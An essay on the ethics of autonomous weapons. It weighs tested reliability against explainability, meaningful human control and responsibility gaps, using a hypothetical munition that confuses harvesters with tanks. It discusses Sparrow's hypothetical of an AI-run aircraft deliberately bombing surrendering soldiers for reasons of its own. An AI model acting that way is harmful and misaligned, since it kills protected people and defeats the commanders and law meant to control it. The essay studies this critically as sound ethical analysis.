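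A commander who orders a gunner to fire at enemy tanks cannot inspect the gunner's brain. If asked why a shape looked like a tank, the gunner may give a reason that had little to do with the decision. The commander relies instead on the gunner's training and record. Requiring software to give an explanation that no soldier could give can therefore seem like a double standard.

There are reasons, however, to treat a gunner and a learned recogniser differently. Most people can guess what a tired gunner might mistake for a tank in fog, because they would tend to make the same mistake, but a recogniser's mistakes are harder to guess. A gunner can also hesitate, ask for confirmation, and answer for the shot afterwards. The comparison therefore shows that commanders can rely on something without knowing how it works inside, but tests of a recogniser have to establish much that a commander can take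 for granted in a person.

### What explanation could cost

The best argument against demanding explanations is that people might die because of the demand. Suppose an army can choose between two recognisers. The first follows rules that any officer can read, and it attacks five in every hundred civilian vehicles it meets. The second is a neural network that nobody can explain, and it attacks one in every hundred. If the army's munitions meet a thousand civilian vehicles during a campaign, the first recogniser will attack about fifty and the second about ten. Choosing the first because it can be explained would mean attacking about forty more civilian vehicles, which would be hard to defend to the families of the people inside.

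The example assumes a trade-off that may not always exist. A written rule works well for the radar-seeking munition described earlier, so an army would gain little by replacing it with an opaque system. The example also assumes that both error rates are known. If the network's rate came from tests in summer and the campaign takes place in winter, the figure of forty lives is a guess. The army could also send neither munition and have a person choose the target. The argument is strong when the opaque system has a clear advantage in tests that resemble the planned use and the realistic alternatives are worse for civilians.

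### Judgement about opaque systems

Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026) that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and a minimum of knowledge about the system. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who picks up subtle cues about what the animal is likely to do. Operators can get to know a system as they would a new colleague, by learning what it does well and recognising when it is near its limits. Explanation techniques may help, but Wood and Rebera think they are not enough on their own.

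So far this supports the view that a commander can do without explanations, but Wood and Rebera do not think good test results are enough. Their default is not to deploy an opaque system. They say a commander who is very unsure how one works should look for a deterministic system, delegate to subordinates or quickly learn more. Users must not use a system unless they have at least a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how severe those mistakes might be. Users with only some understanding should set tight limits on time and area. Wood and Rebera also warn that when a system is both opaque and autonomous, users may be unable to set sensible limits because they do not know which mistakes are possible.

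They would permit deployment only in narrow circumstances. They treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and overload. In their example, a commander can handle the current threats but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might then hand over a limited task, such as intercepting incoming missiles and drones, to keep her judgement for other decisions. They add that anyone who delegates in this way should end the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise they did not need to delegate.

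That last condition seems too strict. If tests showed that an interceptor system endangered fewer civilians than human crews do, a well-rested commander would have as much reason to use it as an exhausted one. It also seems unwise to plan on being exhausted when the enemy may attack again at night.

The comparison with animal handlers has a different limitation. A handler works with the same dog every day and sees its mistakes. A loitering munition destroys itself in its first real attack, perhaps out of radio contact, so its operator would have to learn how it behaves from exercises and simulations. These are also tests, and how much the operator learns from them depends on how closely they resemble the battlefield.

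### Whether this attack is lawful

A success rate is an average over many trials, but the law applies to each attack. Suppose tests show that the farmland munition attacks nine in ten of the tanks it sees and one in fifty of the civilian vehicles. Suppose also that it meets vehicles in random order, strikes once, and makes each mistake independently of the others.

- Over a wood with ten tanks and no civilian vehicles, anything it strikes will be a tank.
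- Over farmland with ten tanks and 150 civilian vehicles, the chance that its strike hits a civilian vehicle is a little under one in four.
- If nine of the tanks have driven off before it arrives, that chance rises to about seven in ten.

The recogniser is equally reliable in all three cases, but the commander's legal position is very different. The last attack would fail even Norway's "more likely than not" standard. The second would meet it, but probably not the "reasonable certainty" that France and Spain ask for. A commander who knows only that the munition did well in trials cannot tell which of these attacks is about to happen.

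Defenders of tested reliability can reply that commanders already act on probabilities. Artillery shells scatter around their aim point, and an informant who reports tanks in a wood may be wrong. Both the law and the directive accept such uncertainty. The legal test concerns the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause. The directive's glossary, in AGORA's copy, defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

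The arithmetic supports this reply. In the third case, the commander lacked an up-to-date count of tanks and civilian vehicles, which an explanation of why the recogniser confuses harvesters with tanks would not have supplied. Tested reliability can therefore still be enough, despite the objection, if commanders receive error rates for each kind of object and combine them with what they know about the place.

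In this form, the view is much closer to that of the ICRC and Article 36. The two sides still disagree about busy places. A defender of tested reliability would permit a launch there if the error rate were low enough, but the ICRC would want civilians to be absent.

Low error rates don't settle every legal question. If an operator could look at the video and call off a weapon's dive towards a harvester, a commander with a duty to verify targets could not skip that check just because such dives are rare.

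Artillery also differs in that gunners know roughly why shells scatter and can correct for wind or a worn barrel, whereas a recogniser's mistakes may follow a pattern that nobody has noticed. An error rate of one in fifty might mean that the recogniser occasionally misjudges any harvester, or that it always misjudges one model in fifty and never the others. If the local farmers all bought that one model, the average is useless to the commander, and every copy of the munition will make the same mistake. Testers can find such a pattern by breaking down their results by model, colour, load and light, but only if they record the feature that matters.

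## The view that people need access to the system's reasons

Access to a recogniser's reasons, meaning whatever in the image raised or lowered its score, would show testers which features of a harvester to record. Even people who rely on testing could accept this as a practical reason for wanting access. Some philosophers think there is a moral reason too. An attack hits one vehicle, with particular people in or near it, and justifying the attack means giving reasons for striking that vehicle. The fact that the weapon is usually right does not seem to be such a reason.

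### Why this vehicle?

A gunner who has fired on a tank can usually explain why, for example that it had a long gun and was heading for friendly lines with two others. When an autonomous munition has struck, the commander can say only that the vehicle scored above the threshold and that 99% of vehicles with such scores in tests were tanks.

A puzzle from the philosophy of law suggests why a success rate might not be enough. Suppose ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell afterwards which one stood aside. Each prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but most people think a court should not convict anyone on that figure alone, because it would be the same for the innocent prisoner. If the commander has only a success rate, a farmer in a harvester seems to be in the innocent prisoner's position.

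Unlike the prison figure, which has nothing to do with any individual prisoner, the recogniser's score is based on an image of this particular vehicle. The score can be evidence about the vehicle, but only if it depends on the features that make something a tank. If it depends on the mud under the wheels, a harvester on a muddy track will score as highly as a tank, and the commander must again rely on how many of the vehicles in the area are tanks.

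Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that people who approve an output without knowing the reasons for it can only say that "the AI said so" and are acting as instruments of the system. They have in mind cases like a bank employee who follows a loan system's advice. Nobody approves the farmland munition's strike, so the commander can give reasons only for the launch. Supporters of this view doubt that those reasons can justify whatever strike follows.

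### The tracking condition

Campaigners and diplomats were calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from an account of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it is their own and responds to reasons. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to run into the street to help a person but be unable to, and this excuses them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people carry out an attack, so the weapon has to respond to reasons too.

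The tracking condition requires a system to "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick, who argued that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Similarly, a weapon tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.

Their main illustration is a recogniser that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did so without error, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classed a husky in snow as a wolf. They also describe a British Goalkeeper gun that classed an Argentine Exocet missile as friendly in the Falklands War because an ally used the same missile. The Royal Navy did not fit Goalkeeper until after that war, so the story cannot be right as told, but a target profile could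 go wrong in this way.

Over farmland, tracking would require something like the following:

- If the vehicle in view is a tank, the munition attacks it.
- If it were a harvester, the munition would leave it alone, in a wide range of light, dust and backgrounds.
- If the tank were on a dry road instead of a muddy track, the munition would still attack it.
- If the tank's crew had climbed out to surrender, or the tank stood outside a clinic, the munition would hold off whenever the commander would have had reason to.

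The munition fails the last requirement however good its recogniser is, because the recogniser has labels only for vehicles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robotic systems of 2018 could not track the reasons that the law of armed conflict makes relevant. A system that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would therefore be outside meaningful human control. But they accept that people could change the environment instead of the machine, for example by giving a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists its own lane. Restricting the munition to a strip of woodland with no civilians works in the same way.

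Tracking differs from a good test record because it concerns what the weapon would do in other circumstances. The wolf recogniser could have passed any number of tests on similar photographs. A defender of tested reliability can reply that the testers should have included photographs of huskies in snow, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say little to rule out this reply. They accept systems that work by probabilities, and suggest that people may have to set a threshold for sufficient reliability. They also do not require anyone to be able to explain an output.

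The best argument for explanations here comes from the word "verifiably". Testers cannot try every field in every kind of weather. Good evidence that the recogniser responds to gun barrels and caterpillar tracks rather than mud would give them reason to expect it to work in fields they have not tried.

### The tracing condition

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it might have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects.

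Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with drunk driving. Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars when they crash, but their responsibility traces back to their decision to drink. Likewise, a commander who has no control over the munition when it dives may be responsible because they decided to launch it. Users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. If the commander checked properly but the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

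A commander using the weapon over farmland could satisfy the tracing condition by learning how the recogniser performs on each kind of vehicle and in each kind of light, finding out that the harvest is under way, and accepting that the villagers would be right to blame whoever ordered a wrong strike. This takes functional understanding and a sense of one's own responsibility, but not knowledge of why any particular vehicle scored highly. The tracing condition is therefore weaker than the view that people need access to the system's reasons, though supporters of that view often appeal to meaningful human control.

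This view is still demanding. The scholar Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without making them able to. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether the general's staff could switch the weapon off in time. Later work, such as *Meaningful human control* (2021), treats tracking and tracing as high-level design requirements and looks for system properties that would satisfy them.

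### Meeting one condition and failing the other

Suppose the recogniser reliably tells tanks from harvesters except when the sun is low, and the army launches the munition at midday over a wood. The programmers know about this flaw but think the munition's use is the commander's business. The commander accepts responsibility for the launch but believes the recogniser never makes mistakes. The munition meets the tracking condition, at least at midday in that wood. It fails the tracing condition, because nobody both understands its limits and feels responsible for what it does. It may do no harm that day, but nobody would think to stop a launch at dusk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe much the same division between programmers and commanders, and say it creates a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame.

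Suppose a different commander knows about the low sun and accepts that the villagers would be right to assign blame for a mistake. This commander wants to spare the farmers but launches at dusk anyway, because the tanks are about to escape. The munition meets the tracing condition but fails the tracking condition, because it would dive on a harvester just as it would on a tank, whatever the commander wants.

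A third commander might launch the same munition at dusk without caring about farmers at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the law. They say the weapon meets both conditions, because it responds to the reasons this commander actually has. They stress that control does not make an attack right, and that the commander would clearly be culpable. But their view implies that a commander could bring a weapon under meaningful control by ceasing to care whom it kills, which is strange.

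In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to clear up an ambiguity in this framework. According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Veluwenkamp holds that the system must track normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not anyone is moved by them. The munition at dusk then also fails the tracking condition under the callous commander, which seems right. But if the farmers' lives give everyone a reason to spare them, tracking that reason does not show who controls the munition. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons belong to people through their roles. They are writing about AI agents that do tasks such as managing a researcher's correspondence, but their answer suits weapons well because the law of attack already assigns duties by role.

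### What people owe to those they harm

So far, explanations have mattered only as a way to improve attacks. Brand and Nannini argue that they also matter to the relationship between the person who makes a decision and the person who bears its effects. They take from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard the view that both sides of a moral duty must be able to imagine swapping places and still accept it. A business owner who asks a bank to judge a loan application on its merits has to accept the same rule if they later work at the bank. Both sides must also be able to share their reasons. Machines cannot take part in this, so a person has to know the reasons and give them. If an officer's own parents farmed in an area where such a munition was operating and it struck them, the officer would presumably expect somebody to be able to explain why.

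This argument gives moral value to one person honestly giving reasons to another, but not the same value to explanation software, which Brand and Nannini themselves call instrumentally valuable.

Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable for harm from being to blame for it. People are answerable if others have the standing to demand a justification from them. They might justify what happened, excuse it, deny that the system caused it, or show that their role did not require them to guard against it. If they can do none of these, they can acknowledge the harm or apologise. Baum and colleagues add that a harmed person is still owed an answer when nobody can reconstruct which factors the system used. On this account, the family of a farmer killed in a harvester could demand an answer even if the recogniser were completely opaque.

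That is good for the family, but it weakens the case for requiring explainable recognisers. Much of what the family would want to know is about people: why the commander sent the munition over working fields, what the army knew about harvesters, and who decided the risk was acceptable. Baum and colleagues likewise ask mainly whether the person in charge set adequate instructions and limits, not whether they foresaw the particular act that caused harm. An explanation of the recogniser's score would help with the narrower question of whether the army could have found the mistake in time. If nobody can tell because the army bought a system that can't be investigated, the army should have to answer for buying it.

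Armed forces may not share an explanation even when they have one, so an explainable recogniser might not help the farmer's family. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) lists the lack of explanations for the people they affect as a ground for contesting automated weapons. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box", in which military secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a system that is already opaque. Marijan notes that Israel has provided little information about the workings of the AI systems that generate targets for its forces in Gaza.

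### Knowing when to override

Suppose an operator is watching the munition's video and can abort the strike. The operator thinks the vehicle is a harvester, but the recogniser has labelled it a tank. The recogniser may have detected a gun barrel under a tarpaulin that the operator missed, or it may have made a mistake it often makes in low sun. Without access to the recogniser's reasons, it is hard to see how the operator could do more than guess. *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* makes the related point that when a system proposes decisions to a person, the person can oversee it effectively only if the proposals are comprehensible.

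This is a good argument, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The law presumes that objects are civilian, so an operator who is really unsure can abort without working out whether the system is right, though this will let some tanks escape. An operator who knows that the recogniser makes more mistakes in low sun also has a reason to distrust it at dusk, even without an explanation of the particular score. And sometimes the operator can check by looking. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* gives the example of a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat, where the human reviewing the footage sees that there is no weapon. The reviewer doesn't need to know why the system made the mistake. Explanations would help more when people cannot easily check the sensor readings themselves, as with radar echoes, and the system's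 mistakes follow no known pattern.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations have "zero value during deployments" of weapons that nobody oversees. Wood thinks reviewing possible explanations before launch would not help much either, because nobody knows in advance the angles, temperatures and lighting in which the weapon will encounter its targets. A list of explanations that covered every possibility would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out something that mattered. Wood concludes that explanations are mainly useful to designers and troubleshooters, and that users need to be able to predict what the weapon will do.

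Wood seems right about the moment of the strike. But commanders get their functional understanding largely from designers and testers. If an explanation helps a designer discover that the recogniser responds to mud, the commander can learn to keep the munition away from muddy tracks without seeing the explanation. Somebody therefore needs access to the system's reasons early enough to warn the people who launch the munition.

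### Who gets the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explanations could help designers escape responsibility. They focus mainly on explanations that a separate method produces after an opaque system has made a decision, and on the people the decision affects. For example, telling loan applicants that they lack collateral may make them seem to have some control over the outcome, even when they cannot get any. Designers can then shift attention from their own choices to the applicants' supposed control or to the algorithm itself.

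They cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm, including one in which people blamed bail algorithms about as much as human judges. They infer from these studies that a system that appears to give reasons will attract more blame, but they don't present an experiment that tests this. They say little about users, beyond suggesting that users may absorb responsibility from designers because users are closer to the harmful decision.

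The worry about users is still serious for weapons. Two seconds before impact, an operator's screen might highlight the parts of a vehicle that supposedly made it look like a tank. If the operator does nothing and the munition destroys what turns out to be a harvester, the manufacturer can say that the operator saw the system's reasons and let the strike go ahead. The explanation makes the operator look more culpable without giving them any more power to prevent the strike.

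Lima and colleagues prefer models that people can follow from the start to opaque ones with explanations added afterwards. They want designers to test explanations with the people who will use them, and to keep records from the decision to commission a system through to any later investigation. In the example, such records could show that the manufacturer knew operators would have two seconds. Lima and colleagues also want binding regulation, since companies might offer explanations voluntarily to avoid stricter rules.

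The tracing condition also suggests that if the operator, through no fault of their own, could not have used the explanation in time, responsibility should trace back to whoever designed the operator's job that way. An explanation should increase a person's share of the blame only if it gave them a real chance to act differently. The objection therefore counts strongly against relying on explanations to make operators responsible, but not against giving designers and investigators access to the system's reasons.

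### When a plausible explanation is false

A false explanation may be worse than none. Suppose the screen highlights a turret-like shape when the high score came from the mud. Without the highlighting, the operator might have looked harder at the video. Wood points out that combatants who have seen a system perform well, and have come to treat its explanations as justifications, may not notice when an explanation is flawed. Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality and spend less time training people with the system they will use.

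Gunners can also be wrong about their own reasons, but an army does not normally rely on a gunner's explanation when it has two seconds to decide whether to stop the shot.

The best reply is that people can test explanations. If the score came from the gun barrel, it should fall when testers hide the barrel and stay about the same when they change the mud. This in effect checks the tracking condition one feature at a time. Researchers still disagree about how accurate current explanation methods are, and Brand and Nannini accept that the moral value of these tools depends on their accuracy. Testers have time for such checks before the army fields the weapon, but an operator with two seconds does not. Until a method has passed these checks, the operator is probably better off with an unmarked video.

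## The view that no transparency can restore responsibility

Some philosophers think that nobody would be to blame if an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people, even if explanation methods improved until testers could say correctly why its recogniser gave any vehicle the score it did. They think the problem comes from using a machine that learns or chooses for itself, and that a better understanding of how the machine works cannot solve it. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, sets out this claim in order to reject it, and separates it from worries about proliferation or abuse by states, which depend on how people happen to use the weapons.

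### Matthias on machines that learn

The argument began with civilian machines, in Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility between a machine's manufacturer and its operator. The manufacturer explains in a manual what the machine will do, and operators take on responsibility when they use it as described. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is to blame and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm and radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive.

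Matthias then supposes that the rover learns. It films the ground it crosses, stores an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
- The operator gave no command that sent the rover into the hole.
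- The programmer wrote a sound learning procedure, but the rover acted on data it had gathered on Mars, so the programmer could not have predicted or prevented what it did.
- Nobody else had more knowledge or control than these two, so nobody is responsible.

Transparency is relevant to the claim that nobody could have foreseen the act. Matthias notes that people can find out what a neural network will do only by testing it. If the machine also keeps learning while it works, those tests go out of date, and so would an explanation. For example, an accurate account of how a rover judged terrain on Monday might be wrong by Friday.

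The argument is therefore weaker against the farmland munition, whose settings stay fixed. In a footnote, Matthias says that error rates do not help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors are still possible. Dismissing error rates matters a great deal for weapons, since an error rate may be the best information a commander has.

Matthias did not want to ban learning machines. The paper concludes that society cannot do without them and that morality and law will have to adapt.

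### Sparrow on weapons that choose

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a harsher conclusion about weapons. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction or mistaken identity. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

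1. It is wrong to use a kind of weapon if there is typically nobody whom others could justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. In any case, a machine that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
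3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence what such a machine does without determining it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody could punish it. Punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer in a way that other people could take seriously.
5. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow defends the opening premise mainly by appealing to respect. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The occasional blameless accident does not violate this condition, since accidents happen in every war.

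The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the premise about punishing machines. Sparrow answers that a machine capable of real suffering would have moral claims of its own, and an army that sent it to war would be risking something like a soldier's life. This dispute matters little for any weapon now in service.

The premise about the commander matters much more. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy means only that people cannot always predict it, using it resembles firing artillery. The commander accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and answers for the deaths. Sparrow thinks the comparison no longer holds once a machine really chooses its targets. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb, but the adults who send the child still do not control what the child does. If so, better prediction will not restore the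 commander's responsibility, just as parents can know exactly what their grown-up daughter will do without being responsible for it.

However, the concession covers most of the weapons discussed so far. The farmland munition compares images with a learned pattern and has no aims of its own. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, which would leave the munition's commander responsible. The argument would apply more naturally to a weapon run by an AI agent that makes its own plans.

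Campaigners have used the argument more broadly. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, say that versions of it generally supply the main moral case against these weapons, and cite a 2012 Human Rights Watch report as an example. Human Rights Watch has recently made a more modest case. Its joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots (Human Rights Watch, 2026) lists "erosion of accountability" among several reasons for a treaty, alongside unlawful killings and algorithmic bias. The treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. If nobody could ever be responsible for what any of them did, regulation could not make the weapons it allowed acceptable. The statement makes more sense as a warning that these weapons make it harder to hold people to account, a problem that better records or clearer duties might reduce.

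### Failures that a standard allows

Simpson and Müller begin their reply with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, and Simpson and Müller hold Kony and the adults under him responsible for the killings. It is negligent to give weapons to anyone who lacks the competence to use them, and negligent people are responsible for the results. This seems right, and it weakens Sparrow's premise about commanders. Someone else can be to blame even for what a fully autonomous adult does, as when one person hires another to commit a murder.

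Simpson and Müller then compare weapons with bridges. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible, and if the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But nobody is to blame if the bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years and the money needed to strengthen it against such a flood could have done more good elsewhere. They call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level".

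For weapons, public authorities would set this level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the conditions it assumes. Each would be to blame for deaths caused by failing in their own task. In Simpson and Müller's example, a weapon that met the standard might still kill one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be to blame for the non-combatants' deaths. They accept this gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon wrong to use. They compare the weapon with a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. The drug's maker may owe those patients compensation without being to blame for selling it.

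They set two moral conditions on the tolerance level. The weapon must expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Similarly, a new dam could burst and drown the villagers below it, but they are still safer with the dam if floods were more likely to drown them without it.

The comparison with a human force is fair to the farmers only if people would otherwise have carried out the attack. If the commander would never have risked a crew over that farmland for a few tanks, the farmers would otherwise have faced no attack, and the munition has made them less safe. Simpson and Müller acknowledge the related worry that such weapons might make going to war too easy, but leave it open. The weapons could also make individual attacks too easy, so a weapon that met their standard on average could still be unfair to people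 in places that only machines would attack.

### Many people, or too little control

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the problem is different within a military chain of command, where responsibility is already divided among many people. Sparrow's list of programmer, commander and machine leaves out many of them, including the ministers who bought the weapon, the lawyers who reviewed it and the officers who wrote the rules for its use.

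A longer list of people helps to assign blame only if someone on it did something wrong, such as a tester who hid the finding about harvesters or a general who ignored it. If forty people each made a small, excusable misjudgement, dividing responsibility among them does not make any of them culpable, and it may make it easier for each to blame the others.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and say that responsibility gaps do not exist. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but no human being can be blamed. They argue that this idea contradicts itself, because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.

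This may defeat the definition, but not Sparrow's argument, which does not require blame to be fitting. Sparrow's premise is that armies should not use weapons when nobody can be held responsible for the killings, and showing that nobody deserves blame would not refute that premise.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more convincing when they explain why people believe in responsibility gaps. Sometimes the harm was only an accident, and people are too quick to assume that someone must be to blame. In other cases someone is to blame indirectly, as a person who sabotages a car is to blame for the crash. They point to "enablers" such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who may be far away when the harm occurs. They also object to asking, as Sparrow does, what we would say if a human being had done the same thing. They say a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and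 it is true that we do not blame young children, but we also do not send them to war.

They propose talking about control gaps instead. A system has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate by behaving as if it responded to moral reasons. Such a gap exposes other people to unacceptable risk, so those who make and regulate the system have a duty to close it. By contrast, a careful, sober driver who hits someone because the sun was in her eyes has had an accident within the range of acceptable risk.

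A practical advantage of this is that people know what to do before anyone dies. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, much as Simpson and Müller's regulators would. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that opaque algorithms make it harder to find out who is to blame, which they distinguish from there being nobody to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) likewise separates "epistemic responsibility gaps" from "control misalignments". Transparency can help investigators find a negligent designer, but it helps with control only if somebody acts on what it reveals, for example by banning launches in low sun.

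### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another way to fill the gap is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. *A Moral Bind?* (2023) examines a proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard to allow an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit", in which the person hopes nothing unforeseen will happen but agrees to take the blame if it does.

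Such a promise would at least give the victims' families someone to go to, but it's less clear that it can make anyone culpable. If you guarantee a friend's loan and the friend defaults, you owe the bank the money, but you haven't defaulted yourself. An officer who accepted the gambit after taking every reasonable precaution would be in a similar position. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves reject the gambit for lethal weapons, because the person who takes it gambles with other people's lives. This objection would rule it out for a munition meant to destroy tanks with their crews inside.

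Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks more of the volunteer. For weapons that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that attention lapses, Devitt proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" before deployment, modelled on the directives in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. To write one, a commander would work through simulations, slowed down or sped up to a human pace, and consult experts about likely outcomes. Devitt says commanders need the freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to do the job, which includes reasoning about probabilities and knowing what makes the system halt. A commander whose staff had supplied only convenient facts would not be deciding freely enough to be morally responsible.

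For the farmland munition, a directive might forbid launches in low sun, state the expected error rate and record why the commander thought the tanks were worth the risk. Such a directive would be useful evidence of what the commander had foreseen, and would make it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had thought about harvesters.

Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and the conversations rarely go deep enough. Devitt hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, because people can restrict what they do and they will not change their minds, but the enemy and the weather will still change. A commander's directive also differs morally from a patient's, because it covers what may happen to a farmer rather than to the person signing it. The directive can show that the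 commander thought carefully about the farmer's risk, but it does not mean that the farmer agreed to it.

### One false match in twenty

Suppose testers tell the commander that one in twenty of the objects the munition identifies as tanks over this farmland, at this time of year, will be something else. One afternoon it dives on a harvester and kills the driver. The commander had foreseen that a mistake like this might happen, but not that it would kill this driver on this afternoon.

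Not knowing what will happen in a particular case is not normally an excuse. We blame someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street, even though they do not know whether they will hit anyone, or whom. It is enough that they foresaw the risk. Matthias is right that the outcome of the next case cannot be guaranteed from an error rate, but people can be to blame for risking an uncertain harm.

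Unlike the brick-thrower, the commander may have a good reason to take the risk. If the tanks were about to shell a town and there was no safer way to stop them, accepting a one-in-twenty chance of a false match might have been justified. The commander would then owe the driver's family an honest account, and the state would probably owe them compensation, but the commander would not be to blame. If the tanks were parked and an observer could have checked the target within the hour, the launch was reckless, and would have been just as reckless if the munition had hit a tank. Philosophers disagree about whether the driver's death makes the commander more blameworthy or is simply bad luck for everyone involved.

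A known rate is enough to make the commander responsible for taking the risk. Blame also depends on whether the risk was justified and whether the commander could reasonably have reduced it.

A launch that ends in a strike has a 5% chance of hitting the wrong target, so no single commander expects to kill a farmer. But if a general approves sixty such launches and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits something other than a tank is about 95%. The general should expect a wrong strike, and therefore has to justify the whole programme, even if each launch seems defensible on its own.

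A commander who knows only the one-in-twenty rate of false matches can only choose whether to launch, but one who also knows that nearly all the false matches are harvesters in low sun can wait until midday, and is more clearly to blame for launching at dusk without good reason. Sparrow says that manufacturers who disclose a limitation pass responsibility to whoever uses the weapon anyway. That seems too generous to a manufacturer who discloses the rate but not the problem with low sun.

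The commander also cannot rely on the error rate from the tests indefinitely. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient's hallucination does not show whether a drug is causing more of them than it should, and one false match is equally uninformative. But if three of the first five strikes came from false matches, the tested rate would be hard to believe. If the true rate were one in twenty and errors were independent, three or more false matches in five strikes would happen less than once in eight hundred times. A commander who kept launching after that could no longer cite the tests as an excuse.

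The hardest case is a kind of error that nobody had noticed before. Suppose every false match in testing was a farm vehicle, and the munition then dives on a coach carrying forty people. The commander had weighed a risk to one driver at a time. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* suggests that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to cause danger. That would cover a commander who knew that testers had hardly tried the system on coaches, but not one who knew only that it could fail, since that is true of every machine. If thorough testing missed the error, there may be nobody to blame. This gap in responsibility is real, but cars and artillery leave similar gaps, and better testing can make it smaller.

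### If the weapon were fully predictable

Suppose the commander could know before launch exactly which vehicle the munition would strike, and when. Matthias's argument would no longer apply, because the commander would know the relevant facts and could prevent the strike by not launching. Morally, the munition would be much like a guided missile with a long delay.

Sparrow could still say that a machine with aims of its own had made the choice, but this hardly seems to matter if a person could foresee the act and decided to set it in motion. Someone who lets a dog out knowing that it will bite a particular child is to blame for the bite, and so is someone who sends a willing killer to a particular house.

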